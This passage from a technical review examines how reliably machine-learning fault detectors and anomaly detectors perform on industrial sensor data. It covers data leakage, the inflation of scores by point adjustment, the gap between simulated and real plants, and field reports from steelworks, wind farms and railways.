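The Case Western result overstates the effect of leakage somewhat. Each model learned from three recordings, one per fault type, and scored almost perfectly on the same bearings at other loads. The unseen bearings also had defects of a different size, so the fall to 0.64 reflects both the change of bearing and the change of defect size. Still, when Vieira and colleagues examined one of these models, the features that most influenced its decisions had similar values for every recording of the same bearing, whatever the load, but often quite different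 values for other bearings with the same fault.

Other leaks matter much less. A common mistake is to compute the averages used to scale the data before splitting it, which lets test data influence training. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) found that this changed the AUROC by about 0.0001 on average in tabular datasets unrelated to machines. Copying a fifth of the test rows into the training set added 0.015. By comparison, testing on bearings that were also in the training data added 0.31 on the Paderborn dataset.

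### How good the detectors are on new bearings

The models in the table above had fixed, untuned settings. In separate experiments, Vieira and colleagues tuned several kinds of model for each data set and averaged the results over 100 different machine-wise splits. The best models scored as follows.

| Data set | Best model | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | Neural network | 0.93 | Inner race 7%, outer race 8%, ball 9%, cage 46% |
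| Paderborn | Neural network | 0.80 | Inner race 24%, outer race 60% |
| Case Western | Random forest | 0.85 | Inner race 27%, outer race 42%, ball 35% |

A detector that guessed at random would have a 90% false-alarm rate at 90% recall. The Paderborn outer-race detector has a 60% rate, which is better, but no maintenance team could use it. The inner-race, outer-race and ball detectors on the Ottawa data might be usable, depending on how rare the faults are.

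Each detector looks for one fault, so an alarm from the outer-race detector counts toward its false-alarm rate even if the bearing has an inner-race fault and a technician would find damage. But a healthy bearing sets off an alarm if any detector fires, which happens more often than with one detector alone. The 90% recall is probably a little high for new bearings because it assumes a threshold picked from the test bearings' own ROC curve to give 90%. A plant has to choose its threshold before it knows how new bearings will score.

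Scores also varied widely around the averages. On the Paderborn dataset, the standard deviation between splits was 0.13, so the same method could look good or nearly useless depending on which bearings the researchers held out.

Mallick and Choi also got low scores on unseen bearings, though they gave their models only about one second of labelled vibration per class. They measured macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results across classes. The best of the three models they compared scored 49% on the Paderborn bearings and 65% on the Ottawa bearings. The same model scored 99% on a different Ottawa data set, where they held out patterns of speed change rather than bearings.

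Simple models did surprisingly well once Vieira and colleagues removed the leakage. On Case Western, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) had an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.75 for the best neural network. It also led on a fourth data set, from Hanoi, by 0.81 to 0.77. The random forest used familiar measures such as RMS and kurtosis, plus the vibration strength at the rates at which a damaged bearing of that shape and speed should knock. Those rates can be calculated from a bearing's geometry and speed, so this measure carries over to new bearings.

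On Paderborn, the same idea raised the neural network's AUROC from 0.55 with the raw waveform as input to 0.80 with the envelope spectrum, which shows how often bursts of vibration repeat. Vieira and colleagues suspect that deep learning became so popular in this field partly because large models are good at memorising, which raises their scores on leaky tests.

### More bearings help more than more recordings

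The detectors did far better on the Ottawa data set than on the Paderborn one, even though the Ottawa training sets contained only 36 recordings and the Paderborn ones 880. The Paderborn recordings came from 11 bearings, each recorded 80 times in one health state. The Ottawa recordings came from 12 bearings, each recorded in three health states. The number of recordings therefore does not explain the difference in results.

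The comparison is imperfect because Ottawa ran all its bearings at a single load and speed. Vieira and colleagues provide firmer evidence from a controlled test. They varied the number of Ottawa bearings per fault type in the training set from one to four, and adjusted the length of training so that every model processed about the same number of samples. The average AUROC rose with each added bearing. It also rose on the Paderborn, Case Western and Hanoi data. Each bearing moved into training leaves one fewer for testing, so the scores with the most training bearings are also the least certain.

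Mallick and Choi found something similar with gearbox recordings. Using six recordings per class instead of one raised their model's macro-F1 from 22% to 51%. Tripling the amount of data taken from the same six recordings raised it only to 55%.

A sensor on one pump can produce any number of readings, but they all describe the same few bearings. To train a fault classifier, a plant needs recordings of many bearings that failed in the same way, and collecting them may take years.

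### Overlapping windows

Leakage can be even more direct when windows overlap. Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, using a NASA record of about 4,000 rows from bearings run to failure. The task was to identify which stage of the run a window came from, such as the first 55% or the last 20%. Each window covered 30 rows and started one row after the previous one, so neighbouring windows shared 29 rows and nearly always had the same label.

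When Shamim and colleagues assigned these windows to training and test sets at random, their neural network was 99.9% accurate. They then cut the record into blocks of about 90 rows, assigned each whole block to training or testing, and made windows only within blocks. Accuracy fell to 30% on average, compared with about 33% for guessing among three classes, and varied between 20% and 60% from one training run to the next.

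That drop of about 70 percentage points shouldn't be attributed to leakage alone, because the block method also produced far fewer training windows, 368 compared with the roughly 2,800 expected from a random 70% of the overlapping ones. Splitting the record into blocks can also leave some classes out of the test set, as happened with larger blocks, where average accuracy was 13%.

Shamim and colleagues also used the block method on two other data sets. Their network was 84% accurate at placing simulated C-MAPSS jet engines in one of four stages of wear, and 72% accurate at identifying the condition of the cooler on a hydraulic test rig. They did not run the random split on either data set, so how much it would have inflated those scores is unknown.

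The 84% may itself be too high, because parts of one engine's life can end up in both the training and test data. The blocks share no rows, but the method cuts the C-MAPSS file into blocks of 150 flights without regard to where one engine ends and the next begins, and the average engine in the file lasts 206 flights.

### Strict tests with high scores

However, the researchers who created the Paderborn data set reported 98.3% accuracy on it, and at least two later papers also reported strong scores, all with what appear to be strict machine-wise splits. If these results hold up, the problem lies with the models that Vieira and colleagues used, and better ones already generalise to new bearings.

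Vieira and colleagues tried to reproduce these results from the published descriptions and could not. Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, later had an AI coding agent rebuild three Paderborn methods with reported accuracies of 99.7–99.9%, including those from the same two later papers. They held out one whole bearing per class, following their understanding of the original descriptions. The rebuilt methods reached 58–67%, and all three misclassified the held-out inner-race bearing as having an outer-race fault.

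The agent's own mistakes could explain the failed reproductions, but it reproduced the published numbers in eight of its 14 attempts, including six of eight on C-MAPSS. It failed on all three Paderborn papers. Chen and colleagues couldn't obtain the original data splits, so these failures don't prove that the published scores are wrong.

Luck may account for part of the gap. A test that holds out one healthy bearing, one with an inner-race fault and one with an outer-race fault can contain thousands of windows, but they come from only three bearings. Getting one bearing wrong limits accuracy to about 67%, and getting all three right gives nearly 100%. A method could therefore score near 100% on a single split without any leakage and still fail on the next three bearings. Vieira and colleagues averaged results over 100 splits, which is a better guide, and their best AUROC on Paderborn was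 0.80.

### Leaks that a machine-wise split does not stop

Keeping training and test machines separate is necessary, but a model can still learn shortcuts from how people collected the data. Chen and colleagues found one in recordings from air-handling units, the large fans and filters that ventilate buildings. The experimenters had introduced faults into all the units on the same schedule, so the time of a reading was enough to predict the fault. Most of the strongest AI agents built models that used this shortcut. Testing on held-out units did not expose it because those units followed the same schedule.

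Chen and colleagues then shifted each unit's clock by a random amount and ran the same models again. They scored each model by how much of a simple baseline's error it removed, with a maximum score of 100. Models that had scored up to 86 before the shift scored about 18 or lower after it.

Factories often don't record which bearing was in which machine when. Vieira and colleagues suggest splitting the data by sensor in that case, since each sensor usually sits next to one bearing. But a sensor also picks up vibration from other bearings nearby, so it is safer to hold out groups of nearby sensors, or entire machines if there are enough of them, as Poland and colleagues did.

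The right train-test split depends on where the plant will use the model. Holding out bearings on one test rig is a reasonable check for a plant that will replace bearings in the same machine, but it is too easy for a model that a vendor sells for use on equipment the vendor has never measured. In *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2026), a model trained on many machines was less than 50% accurate on all but one of the unfamiliar ones. Researchers have started to publish shared tests with fixed splits, such as *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, which at least makes it harder to choose a split that is too easy by accident.

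## How good are anomaly detectors on plant sensor data?

Engineers train an anomaly detector only on data from normal operation, so a plant can have one without first collecting data from dozens of failed machines. Published detectors often score above 0.8 out of 1 on recordings from small water plants, but much of that score comes from a scoring rule under which random guessing does even better. Without the rule, principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that plants have used for monitoring since the early 1990s, matches or beats most deep networks. In a test of thirty detectors on real distillation columns, the best score was 0.72.

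### Turning fifty sensors into one alarm

A plant with 50 sensors produces 50 readings at every moment, and the detector has to reduce them to one number to compare with a threshold.

Some detectors use a model to predict each sensor's next reading from the last few. The error is the difference between the predicted and actual readings.

Other detectors reconstruct the sensor readings, as an autoencoder does, and PCA is a simpler way to do this. Suppose a pump's flow and motor current normally rise and fall together, so that plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. PCA finds that line, reconstructs each new pair of readings as the nearest point on it, and measures the distance between the pair and its reconstruction. If a worn impeller reduces the flow while the current stays the same, the pair moves off the line, even if both readings are ordinary on their own. With 51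 sensors, the line becomes a flat surface with perhaps 30 dimensions, but the calculation is the same.

A detector can also score each moment by its distance from the most similar moment in the normal record. *PaAno* (Park and Kang, 2026) does this with short windows of data, after a small neural network converts each window into a list of numbers.

Forecasting and reconstruction methods give one error per sensor. Detectors commonly divide each error by how much that sensor's errors usually vary, so that a noisy flow meter's errors don't hide a steady thermometer's, and then use the largest result as the anomaly score.

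If an alarm threshold is set so that 99% of normal moments fall below it, it should flag about 1% of later normal moments. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where Does Detection Fail?* using data from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small water-treatment plant built for research. In the later recording, the threshold flagged 78–80% of normal moments for four of the five detectors and 1.3% for the fifth. The four rates were so high because the errors during normal running had grown since the training period.

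Most published scores hide this problem because researchers usually try every threshold on the test data and report the best result.

### How point adjustment rewards random guessing

The usual score is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test has 1,000 readings, and a fault lasts for 100 of them. A detector flags one reading during the fault and nothing else. Its precision is 100% but its recall is 1%, so its F1 is 0.02.

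Many researchers apply "point adjustment" before they calculate F1. If the detector flags any reading during a fault, they count every reading in that fault as flagged. For example, if a test contains one fault lasting 100 readings and the detector flags only one of them, with no false alarms, point adjustment raises F1 from 0.02 to 1.

*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), a survey of such measures, explains that the adjustment is used because one alarm is enough for an operator to look into the whole episode. That is a fair argument about recall, but the 99 extra detections also raise precision, although the detector never made them.

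A program that flags 2% of the same readings at random would, on average, flag 2 readings during the fault and 18 healthy ones, for a precision of 10%, a recall of 2% and an F1 of 0.03. After adjustment, it has 100 correct detections and 18 false ones, which raises its precision to 85%, its recall to 100% and its F1 to 0.92. It scores zero only if it misses all 100 faulty readings, which has a 13% chance of happening (0.98 to the power of 100). That chance is smaller for longer faults.

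Kim et al. (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, showed that random scores could look state-of-the-art after point adjustment. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, repeated the check on SWaT and on WADI, a water-distribution plant built for the same purpose. The faults in both are attacks that researchers staged on the plants' controls, not worn equipment. The table shows F1 with and without point adjustment, at the best threshold for the test data. GDN is a neural network that learns which sensors depend on each other, and Anomaly Transformer is a larger network.

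| Method | SWaT, adjusted | SWaT, plain | WADI, adjusted | WADI, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.963 | 0.218 | 0.783 | 0.101 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.560 | 0.209 |
| GDN | 0.866 | 0.810 | 0.767 | 0.347 |
| PCA | 0.895 | 0.833 | 0.621 | 0.501 |
| Distance to nearest normal reading | 0.847 | 0.782 | 0.372 | 0.281 |
| Any sensor outside its training range | 0.234 | 0.231 | 0.129 | 0.101 |

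With point adjustment, random guessing outscores all seven published models that Sarfraz and colleagues tested on these two data sets. Without the adjustment, random guessing scores 0.218 on SWaT, about the same as flagging every reading.

### Simple methods against deep networks

PCA has the best plain F1 in the table on both plants. Sarfraz and colleagues also trained a linear model to copy the outputs of each deep network. On SWaT, the copy of GDN scored 0.808 and the original scored 0.810, so anything nonlinear the network had learned made almost no difference to detection. Kim et al. found that even an untrained network detected anomalies about as well as existing methods when scored without point adjustment.

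These results may partly reflect poor tests. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) note in *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* that a one-line rule on individual sensors separates most of the faults in such data sets, so a sophisticated model can add little. The range rule in the table does badly, probably because normal readings in the later recordings also leave the training range, but a rule that measures how far a reading strays could still rank the attacks higher. Many papers on WADI also use only 112 of its 127 sensors without explaining why, and PCA's plain F1 is 0.655 on the smaller set, compared with 0.501 on the full set. Sarfraz and colleagues pass on advice from Eamonn Keogh, a critic of these benchmarks, that researchers should stop using SWaT.

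Labels are also a problem. Park and Kang describe benchmarks in which some readings labelled as anomalies look just like normal ones. A detector's score drops when it correctly leaves these readings unflagged.

TSB-AD, a benchmark that Liu and Paparrizos published in 2024, tries to fix these faults. They corrected the labels and dropped point adjustment. The benchmark contains 1,070 selected recordings from 40 data sets, with separate lists for tuning and for final scores, according to *No Scale Left Behind* (2026). *PaAno+* (2026) counts 350 single-sensor and 180 multi-sensor test recordings, in which about 5% of readings are anomalous. Classical methods and simple networks still beat complex networks, especially on single-sensor data, according to a summary by Ebmeier, Ludwig and colleagues (2025) in *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions*. Only part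 of TSB-AD is industrial. Besides SWaT, it covers web servers, spacecraft, medical signals and finance.

Learning from data can still help if the network is small. Park and Kang report that PaAno, which uses a compact network to compare windows of a time series, beat every other method they tested on TSB-AD. Ebmeier and colleagues tested a fairly simple network on real household solar-heating systems that were not in its training data. It generalised better than the other methods, but PCA remained competitive on some measures.

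Pretrained time-series models learn from large collections of recordings from many fields, and could in principle save a plant from training its own detector. *Time Series Foundational Models* (2024) found them good at forecasting but worse than statistical methods and ordinary deep networks at detecting anomalies. Park and Kang still saw no significant advantage over simpler methods in 2026. The gap with other deep networks has probably closed, because *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026) ranks one pretrained model, Time-RCD, above all the other non-classical methods in its comparison on TSB-AD, though that ranking leaves out PCA and its relatives. Chronos, another pretrained model in the same work, ran only on single-sensor data, and a model that looks at one sensor at a time can't detect that a pump's flow and current no longer match.

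### What a good score should reward

Plain F1 is also flawed because it counts eighteen false readings the same whether they form one false alarm or eighteen, and an operator would much prefer one alarm.

In *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025) defined nine properties that a measure of detector performance should have and found that none of 37 existing measures has all nine. Of the four F1 variants in the table, range-based F1 measures how much each alarm overlaps a fault, and affiliation F1 gives credit for alarms close to a fault.

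| A measure should reward a detector for... | Plain F1 | Point-adjusted F1 | Range-based F1 | Affiliation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| catching one more fault | yes | yes | no | no |
| not repeating an alarm for the same fault | no | no | no | no |
| flagging fewer healthy readings, with equally many alarms | no | no | no | no |
| raising fewer separate false alarms | no | no | no | no |
| raising no false alarm instead of one, even if it flags less of the fault | no | yes | no | no |
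| flagging more of a fault without extra alarms | yes | no | yes | no |
| raising the first alarm earlier | no | no | no | no |
| flagging the early part of a fault rather than the late part | no | no | no | no |

The ninth property is that the score should not depend on when false alarms occur. Plain and point-adjusted F1 have this property, but the other two do not.

A "no" means that the property fails in some cases, though it may hold in others. For example, plain F1 usually drops when a detector flags more healthy readings, but it stays at zero if the detector has caught no anomalies.

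Point-adjusted F1 doesn't reward early alarms, and for safety this is its most important flaw. If a sensor takes a reading every 30 seconds, a fault that spans 100 readings lasts about 50 minutes, and the score is the same whether the detector raises the alarm in the first minute or the last.

Wagner and colleagues also propose a measure, LARM, that has all nine properties, but it is a poor fit for a hazardous plant. Catching every fault adds less than 1 point in total, while each false alarm subtracts at least 2. A detector that caught ten faults out of ten and raised one false alarm would therefore score below one that never raised an alarm. Their second measure, ALARM, has an adjustable tolerance for false alarms. By default, one caught fault makes up for two false alarms, but a plant that handles hot solvent might reasonably set the tolerance much higher.

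Their analysis excludes measures that use the detector's raw scores, such as VUS-PR, the main measure in TSB-AD. VUS-PR is the area under the curve of precision against recall, with some tolerance at the edges of each fault. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether random guessing can score well on the measures that replaced point adjustment. On 250 recordings with one fault each, a single random attempt rarely came close to the best real detector. But researchers often report the best of many runs, so Lyu also took the best of 41 random attempts. This reached 90% of the best real detector's score on 98% of the recordings under affiliation F1 and on 60% under VUS-ROC, the equivalent measure based on the ROC curve, but on only 8% under VUS-PR.

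The difference arises because faults are rare. They fill about 0.3% of a typical recording, so nearly all of a random detector's alarms are false and its precision stays near 0.3% over repeated attempts. A random score has an area under the ROC curve of 0.5 on average, but with only one fault the area varies a lot between attempts, so the best of many can look impressive.

### Simulated plants and real ones

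Much of the evidence on chemical plants comes from the Tennessee Eastman process, a computer model of a plant with a reactor, condenser, separator, compressor and stripper. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026) describes the data as readings taken every three minutes, with 20 simulated faults.

Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, ran 30 detectors, 26 of them deep networks, on this simulator and on a real pilot plant in Straubing, Germany. The plant distils about five tonnes a year and has 34 sensors and actuators. Some of its faults, such as clogging, overheating and instrument failures, arose during normal operation, and the operators caused others on purpose. The detectors' average F1 was 0.859 on the simulator and 0.532 on the real data. The table breaks down the real data by the liquid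 in the distillation columns, including OME, a family of ethers that the plant purified. The table's last column, calculated from the share of faulty readings, is for comparison.

| Real data | Readings labelled faulty | Average F1 of 30 detectors | Best F1 | Plain F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 25% | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Butanol and water | 41% | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
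| OME | 36% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.53 |

The average detector scored barely higher than a permanent alarm on the water data and lower on the butanol data. The comparison is rough because Hartung and colleagues used a version of F1 based on overlap, which penalises one long alarm that covers several faults. Their other measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, gives a similar impression. The detectors averaged 0.361, while random scores would average about 0.34 on the ordinary version of this measure, because 34% of readings are faulty on average.

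Deep networks had an average best F1 of 0.62, against 0.56 for the four classical methods. This seems to contradict Sarfraz and colleagues, but each average uses the group's best method for each liquid. Picking the best of 26 deep networks rather than the best of four classical methods would favor the deep group even if all the methods were equally good. Still, several deep networks beat every classical method on all three liquids, so the lead is probably not all luck.

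Hartung and colleagues give three reasons why the simulator is easier. Its faults are usually sudden steps that persist, while real ones mostly develop gradually. Real sensors are 5 to 20 times noisier. Automatic controllers also hide faults. If a heat exchanger slowly clogs, for example, the controller opens the steam valve further and the temperature stays on target, so the fault shows up only in the valve position.

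The simulator's labels can also be misleading. In one faulty run that Hartung and colleagues plot in their supporting information, the pressure drops only after about 170 readings, but the whole run is labelled faulty. If the run has the usual 960 readings, a perfect detector would be marked wrong on the first 18% of them.

In *NoBOOM*, Wagner, Hartung and colleagues (2025) published what they describe as the first collection of labelled anomaly data from real chemical processes, including one running at the chemical company BASF.

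### Detection at three false alarms a day

F1 doesn't show how many alarms an operator would have to handle. Blakely (2026) set that number first in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*. A detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day, and 1% means about 29.

Blakely, a researcher at Argonne National Laboratory, compared how well 11 detectors flag disturbances in data from the Tennessee Eastman simulator and from a real test loop that circulates hot liquid sodium. Software added the disturbances, which imitate cyberattacks, to recordings of normal running. They stay within the plant's limits but often fall outside its usual behaviour. The table shows the share of disturbed readings that the best detector in each group flagged at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, for five of the disturbances.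 The classical group consists of PCA and three other statistical methods, and the neural group has two networks.

| Disturbance | Real loop, classical | Real loop, neural | Simulator, classical | Simulator, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 100% | 1% | 100% | 90% |
| Small setpoint changes like an operator's | 100% | 12% | 100% | 1% |
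| Artificial oscillation in flow readings | 6% | 1% | 100% | 34% |
| Old readings replayed as live ones | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the real loop, classical methods flagged every disturbed reading for seven of the nine disturbances, but detectors in a working plant are unlikely to do as well. These detectors had trained on the same period of normal running that Blakely then disturbed, their thresholds came from the test data, and the best detector was chosen separately for each disturbance. The disturbances also exist only in the recordings, so no controller reacted to them and masked them, whereas masking by controllers made the distillation faults hard to detect.

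The choice of detector matters even among classical methods. Change-point detection, which looks at how fast readings change, had an AUROC of 0.50 on a constant offset, the same as guessing, because adding a fixed amount to every reading leaves the differences between readings unchanged. On sensors frozen at a fixed value, it scored about 0.44, worse than guessing, because frozen readings change less than healthy ones. PCA detected the frozen sensors perfectly. Plants would benefit from running at least two detectors that measure different things.

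### Faults that detectors catch and miss

Detectors work best on sudden, large changes that persist, such as a sensor that gets stuck far from its usual value or a flow that stops while the pump still draws current.

Slow drift is much harder to detect. Early on, the readings stay within normal variation, and Hartung and colleagues point out that waiting for clearer evidence delays the alarm. In distillation, faults develop over 10 to 60 minutes, and wear in a bearing can take months. Regularly updating the detector's baseline for normal operation can make this worse, because the drift becomes part of the baseline. When Shi and colleagues updated one detector every hour from the previous 12 hours of data, its AUROC on SWaT fell from 0.887 to 0.518, close to guessing. But never updating isn't safe either, since the same kind of update raised GDN's AUROC on WADI from 0.450 to 0.785.

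Faults already present in the training data cause a similar problem, and there may be more of them than plant staff think. In the training part of the Straubing data, faults make up 20% of the water readings and 24% of the butanol readings. The researchers labelled every fault, but a plant that trains on last year's records usually has no labels for finding and removing them.

Some faults keep every sensor within its usual range but break the relationship between sensors. Flexible neural networks can be bad at detecting these faults because they may accurately reconstruct combinations of readings they never saw in training. Apartsin and Aperstein isolated the faults that a simple check on each sensor misses. On those, the well-known reconstruction networks USAD and TranAD had AUROCs of 0.30 to 0.48, so they tended to rate faulty moments as more normal than healthy ones. A detector that estimated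 how likely each combination of readings was during normal operation reached 0.849 on these faults in HAI, an industrial-control test rig.

No method can detect a fault that leaves the data unchanged. The replayed readings in Blakely's test are an extreme case, since they are real normal readings from an earlier time, and all the detectors scored zero or close to it on them. Similarly, if a pipe wall is corroding and no instrument measures its thickness, the pressure and flow may look normal until the pipe leaks.

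The tests are also weakest for the most dangerous failures. Hartung and colleagues note that severe equipment failures and faults that spread from one unit to the next are difficult or unsafe to reproduce in a pilot plant, so their scores are little evidence of how detectors would handle such failures.

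## How well do predictions work in running factories?

In a running factory, people repair, replace and adjust machines while the model is making predictions, and nobody labels every fault afterwards. Reports from factories, power plants and steelworks show that models can flag real faults days or even months ahead. The reports seldom show how many faults the models missed, and they can't separate the effect of predictions on downtime from the effect of other changes the plant made at the same time.

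### Seventy-two machines in nine factories

Poland and colleagues ran the most detailed of these tests, on the 30-day fault forecast used as an example earlier. Their records cover 72 machines of one type, in nine factories in Europe, the Middle East and the United States, from January 2024 to December 2025. They trained the model on 43 machines, tuned it on 14 and tested it on the other 15.

They also tested 18 other models on the same 15 machines. The table shows some of the results for 30-day forecasts. The last row is for a program that never raises an alarm, which is 72.7% accurate because 27.3% of the test windows preceded a fault.

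| Model | F1 | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland and colleagues' model | 80.0% | 80.2% | 81.8% | 82.4% |
| RoBERTa (best rival) | 77.5% | 76.9% | 78.6% | 77.9% |
| LSTM | 58.4% | 58.0% | 58.2% | 57.6% |
| XGBoost | 52.8% | 50.8% | 49.7% | 50.4% |
| Always "no fault" | 0% | 0% | none | 72.7% |

The model's 82.4% accuracy compares with 72.7% for a program that never raises an alarm, which was right more often than 17 of the 18 rivals. The model probably does worse against that program on shorter forecasts. If faults come at random, a fault in 27.3% of 30-day periods means roughly one per machine every three months, so only about 7% of 7-day periods would contain one. Never raising an alarm would then be right 93% of the time, compared with the model's 77% at 7 days. The model's AUROC at 30 days, 0.820 against 0.724 for the next best model, is better evidence that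 it has learned something, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common faults are.

The size of its lead over the other models is less certain. F1 cannot exceed the ordinary average of precision and recall, even when researchers calculate the scores for each unit and then average them over all units, as Poland and colleagues did. But eight of the 18 other models have a 30-day F1 above that limit. XGBoost's is 52.8%, while its precision and recall average 50.3%. Either some of those numbers are wrong or they were calculated from different sets of cases.

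The competing models also used features the researchers had designed for their own model, and may not have been tuned as carefully. The strongest of them, RoBERTa, is a network pretrained on text, and there is too little documentation of how it was given sensor data for anyone else to repeat the test.

The test also has less independent data than its number of windows suggests, because successive windows share 719 of their 720 hours. Poland and colleagues resampled windows to get a 95% interval of 0.819 to 0.821 for the AUROC, and they warn that this interval doesn't show how the score would vary between machines. Scores on the Paderborn bearings changed by about 0.13 from one set of held-out bearings to the next, so testing on a different 15 machines could easily change this AUROC by far more than 0.001.

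Each score also comes from a single training run, so the effect of a different random start is unknown. The researchers spread the machines from all nine factories over the training, tuning and test sets. The result is therefore fair evidence of how the model would perform on a new machine in one of those factories, but, as they acknowledge, little evidence of how it would perform in a different factory.

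### Alarms counted in other plants

Few other field reports describe their tests in as much detail, but some count alarms against real events.

In continuous casting of steel, molten steel cools in a mould until a solid shell forms around it. If the shell sticks to the mould and tears, liquid steel pours out, which steelworkers call a breakout. *Productivity Enhancement by Prediction of Liquid Steel Breakout during Continuous Casting Process* describes six months of field trials of a neural network in 2021, covering about 5,300 batches of steel and 13 breakouts. The network detected all 13 breakouts and raised 6 false alarms, while the plant's existing warning system missed all 13 and raised 195 false alarms. *An Intelligent Logic-Based Mold Breakout Prediction System Algorithm*, about the Bokaro steel plant, reports the same months, number of batches and 13 breakouts, but 3 false alarms.

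These results are hard to interpret. An early alarm lets operators slow the casting so that the torn shell heals, and the first paper reports that all the tears healed. It also says that the breakouts happened because the old system missed them. These claims can't both be true of the same 13 events. The comparison is probably also unfair to the old system, because any breakout it caught in time would have been prevented and left out of the count. The reported "prediction accuracy ratio" of 100% doesn't match the published formula, which divides correct alarms by the total of correct, false and missed alarms and gives 13 out of 19, or 68%.

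Wind farms offer examples of long warnings. *Wind Turbine Main Bearing Fault Prognosis Based Solely on SCADA Data* uses only the data that turbines routinely record. On one turbine, an alarm came on 4 February 2018, three and a half months before a breakdown on 21 May. It stopped after eight days, so a technician who waited to see whether it would persist might have dismissed it. The second alarm came on 1 April, on a turbine with a sound main bearing but a broken gearbox. According to the work orders, a crew was already replacing the gearbox, a job that ran from 22 March to 11 April. *Wind Turbine Condition Monitoring Using the SSA-Optimized Self-Attention BiLSTM Network* tests its method on two real main-bearing failures. Two known failures can show that the data contained a warning sign, but not how often the same sign appears on healthy turbines.

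At a solar power plant, the method in *Fault Prediction and Early-Detection in Large PV Power Plants* flagged over 93% of faults, with a false-alarm rate of almost 13%. If that rate is based on daily readings, a healthy inverter would set off a false alarm about once a week. At a second plant, the method warned of a sensor failure in one inverter 11 days ahead but missed a communication error in the same inverter.

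The nuclear result is harder to compare with the others. *Enhancing failure prediction in nuclear industry* (Mahamadou Saley, Moyaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for one piece of nuclear equipment, a model trained on data alone reached an F1 of 56% and could predict only 3 hours ahead. With knowledge from documents and equipment experts built in, the model reached an F1 of 93% at 24 hours. Expert knowledge may well have helped, but the forecast period also changed. A fault is more likely within 24 hours than within 3, so even a program that always predicts a fault would get a higher F1 at 24 hours.

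Some plants have too few recorded failures to train a fault classifier. Hermansa, Kozielski and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor-Based Predictive Maintenance with Reduction of False Alarms*, found this with coal crushers at a power plant and gantries in a steelworks. They instead used an outlier detector, followed by a second model that learns from the dispatcher's decisions to accept or reject each alarm. Adding the second model cut false alarms by 90% on average, though a plant can't tell from this percentage how many would remain. The method also assumes that the dispatcher can judge the machine's condition. If the dispatcher rejects a genuine early warning, the second model learns to suppress similar ones.

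### Cautious thresholds and missed failures

Rossi, Mariani and Riganelli (2025), in *From PREVENTion to REACTion*, show that suppressing false alarms can have drawbacks. They tested an autoencoder on the compressed-air system of ships built by the Italian company Fincantieri, using eight simulated fault scenarios that the company supplied. They also used ten faulty runs of a factory milling machine from a public data set.

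The detector raises an alarm when its reconstruction error exceeds the average error in training by a chosen number of standard deviations. The table shows the total number of false alarms (alarms before the fault began) in the eight ship scenarios and the number of milling runs in which the detector gave no warning.

| Standard deviations above average error | False alarms, 8 ship scenarios | Faulty milling runs with no warning, out of 10 |
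|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2,485 | 0 |
| 4.5 | 283 | 0 |
| 6 | 71 | 0 |
| 7.5 | 29 | 0 |
| 9 | 13 | 4 |
| 10.5 | 9 | 7 |

In some of the ship scenarios, too, the stricter thresholds led to no prediction at all.

A threshold of 7.5 looks like a good choice here, but the researchers could tell only because they had faulty runs to test it on. A plant without recorded failures has to choose a threshold using only healthy data. Rossi and colleagues tried this by looking for the point beyond which raising the threshold removes few more false alarms. That gave 4.5, which still left 283 false alarms in the ship scenarios. They concluded that someone who knows the equipment has to set the threshold by judgement.

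### Faults that nobody detected

A technician can check an alarm by inspecting the machine, but usually has no reason to inspect it when the model raises no alarm. Field reports can therefore give a model's precision, but most can't give its recall.

Railway points, the movable rails that switch trains between tracks, are safety-critical, though they are not factory equipment. Ci, Di Santi and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable, Technology-Agnostic Diagnosis and Predictive Maintenance for Point Machine using Deep Learning*, applied a model to the power drawn by the motors that move the points. On 28 motors in a metro system, the model flagged 178 of 58,407 movements over 121 days. On 17 motors of another type, it flagged 21 of 13,119 movements over 60 days. Experts confirmed all 199 as genuine anomalies.

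That is very good precision, although 199 correct alarms are still compatible with a true precision of about 98.5%, well below the 99.99% that Ci and colleagues claim. It is less clear how many faults the model missed among the more than 71,000 movements it passed as normal. For one of the two field systems, the researchers list the miss rate as not available, because in passenger service they can't know whether an undetected anomaly exists. For the other, they give a rate of 0.12% from a laboratory bench with one motor, where they split the movements at random, so the same motor appears in both training and test data. That rate is also puzzling, because the bench test set should contain about 150 faulty movements, and a single miss would be 0.7%.

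Operators can find missed failures by checking whether an alarm came before each breakdown. *Predictive Maintenance in Building Facilities* reports a live test of this kind on boilers and ventilation units, which lasted 45 days in spring 2020. The model raised four alerts. Technicians confirmed two, both issued two days ahead, and found no problem behind the other two. The report also includes a miss, an air-handling unit that failed without an alert. The model therefore caught two of three failures, which is too small a sample to estimate a detection rate.

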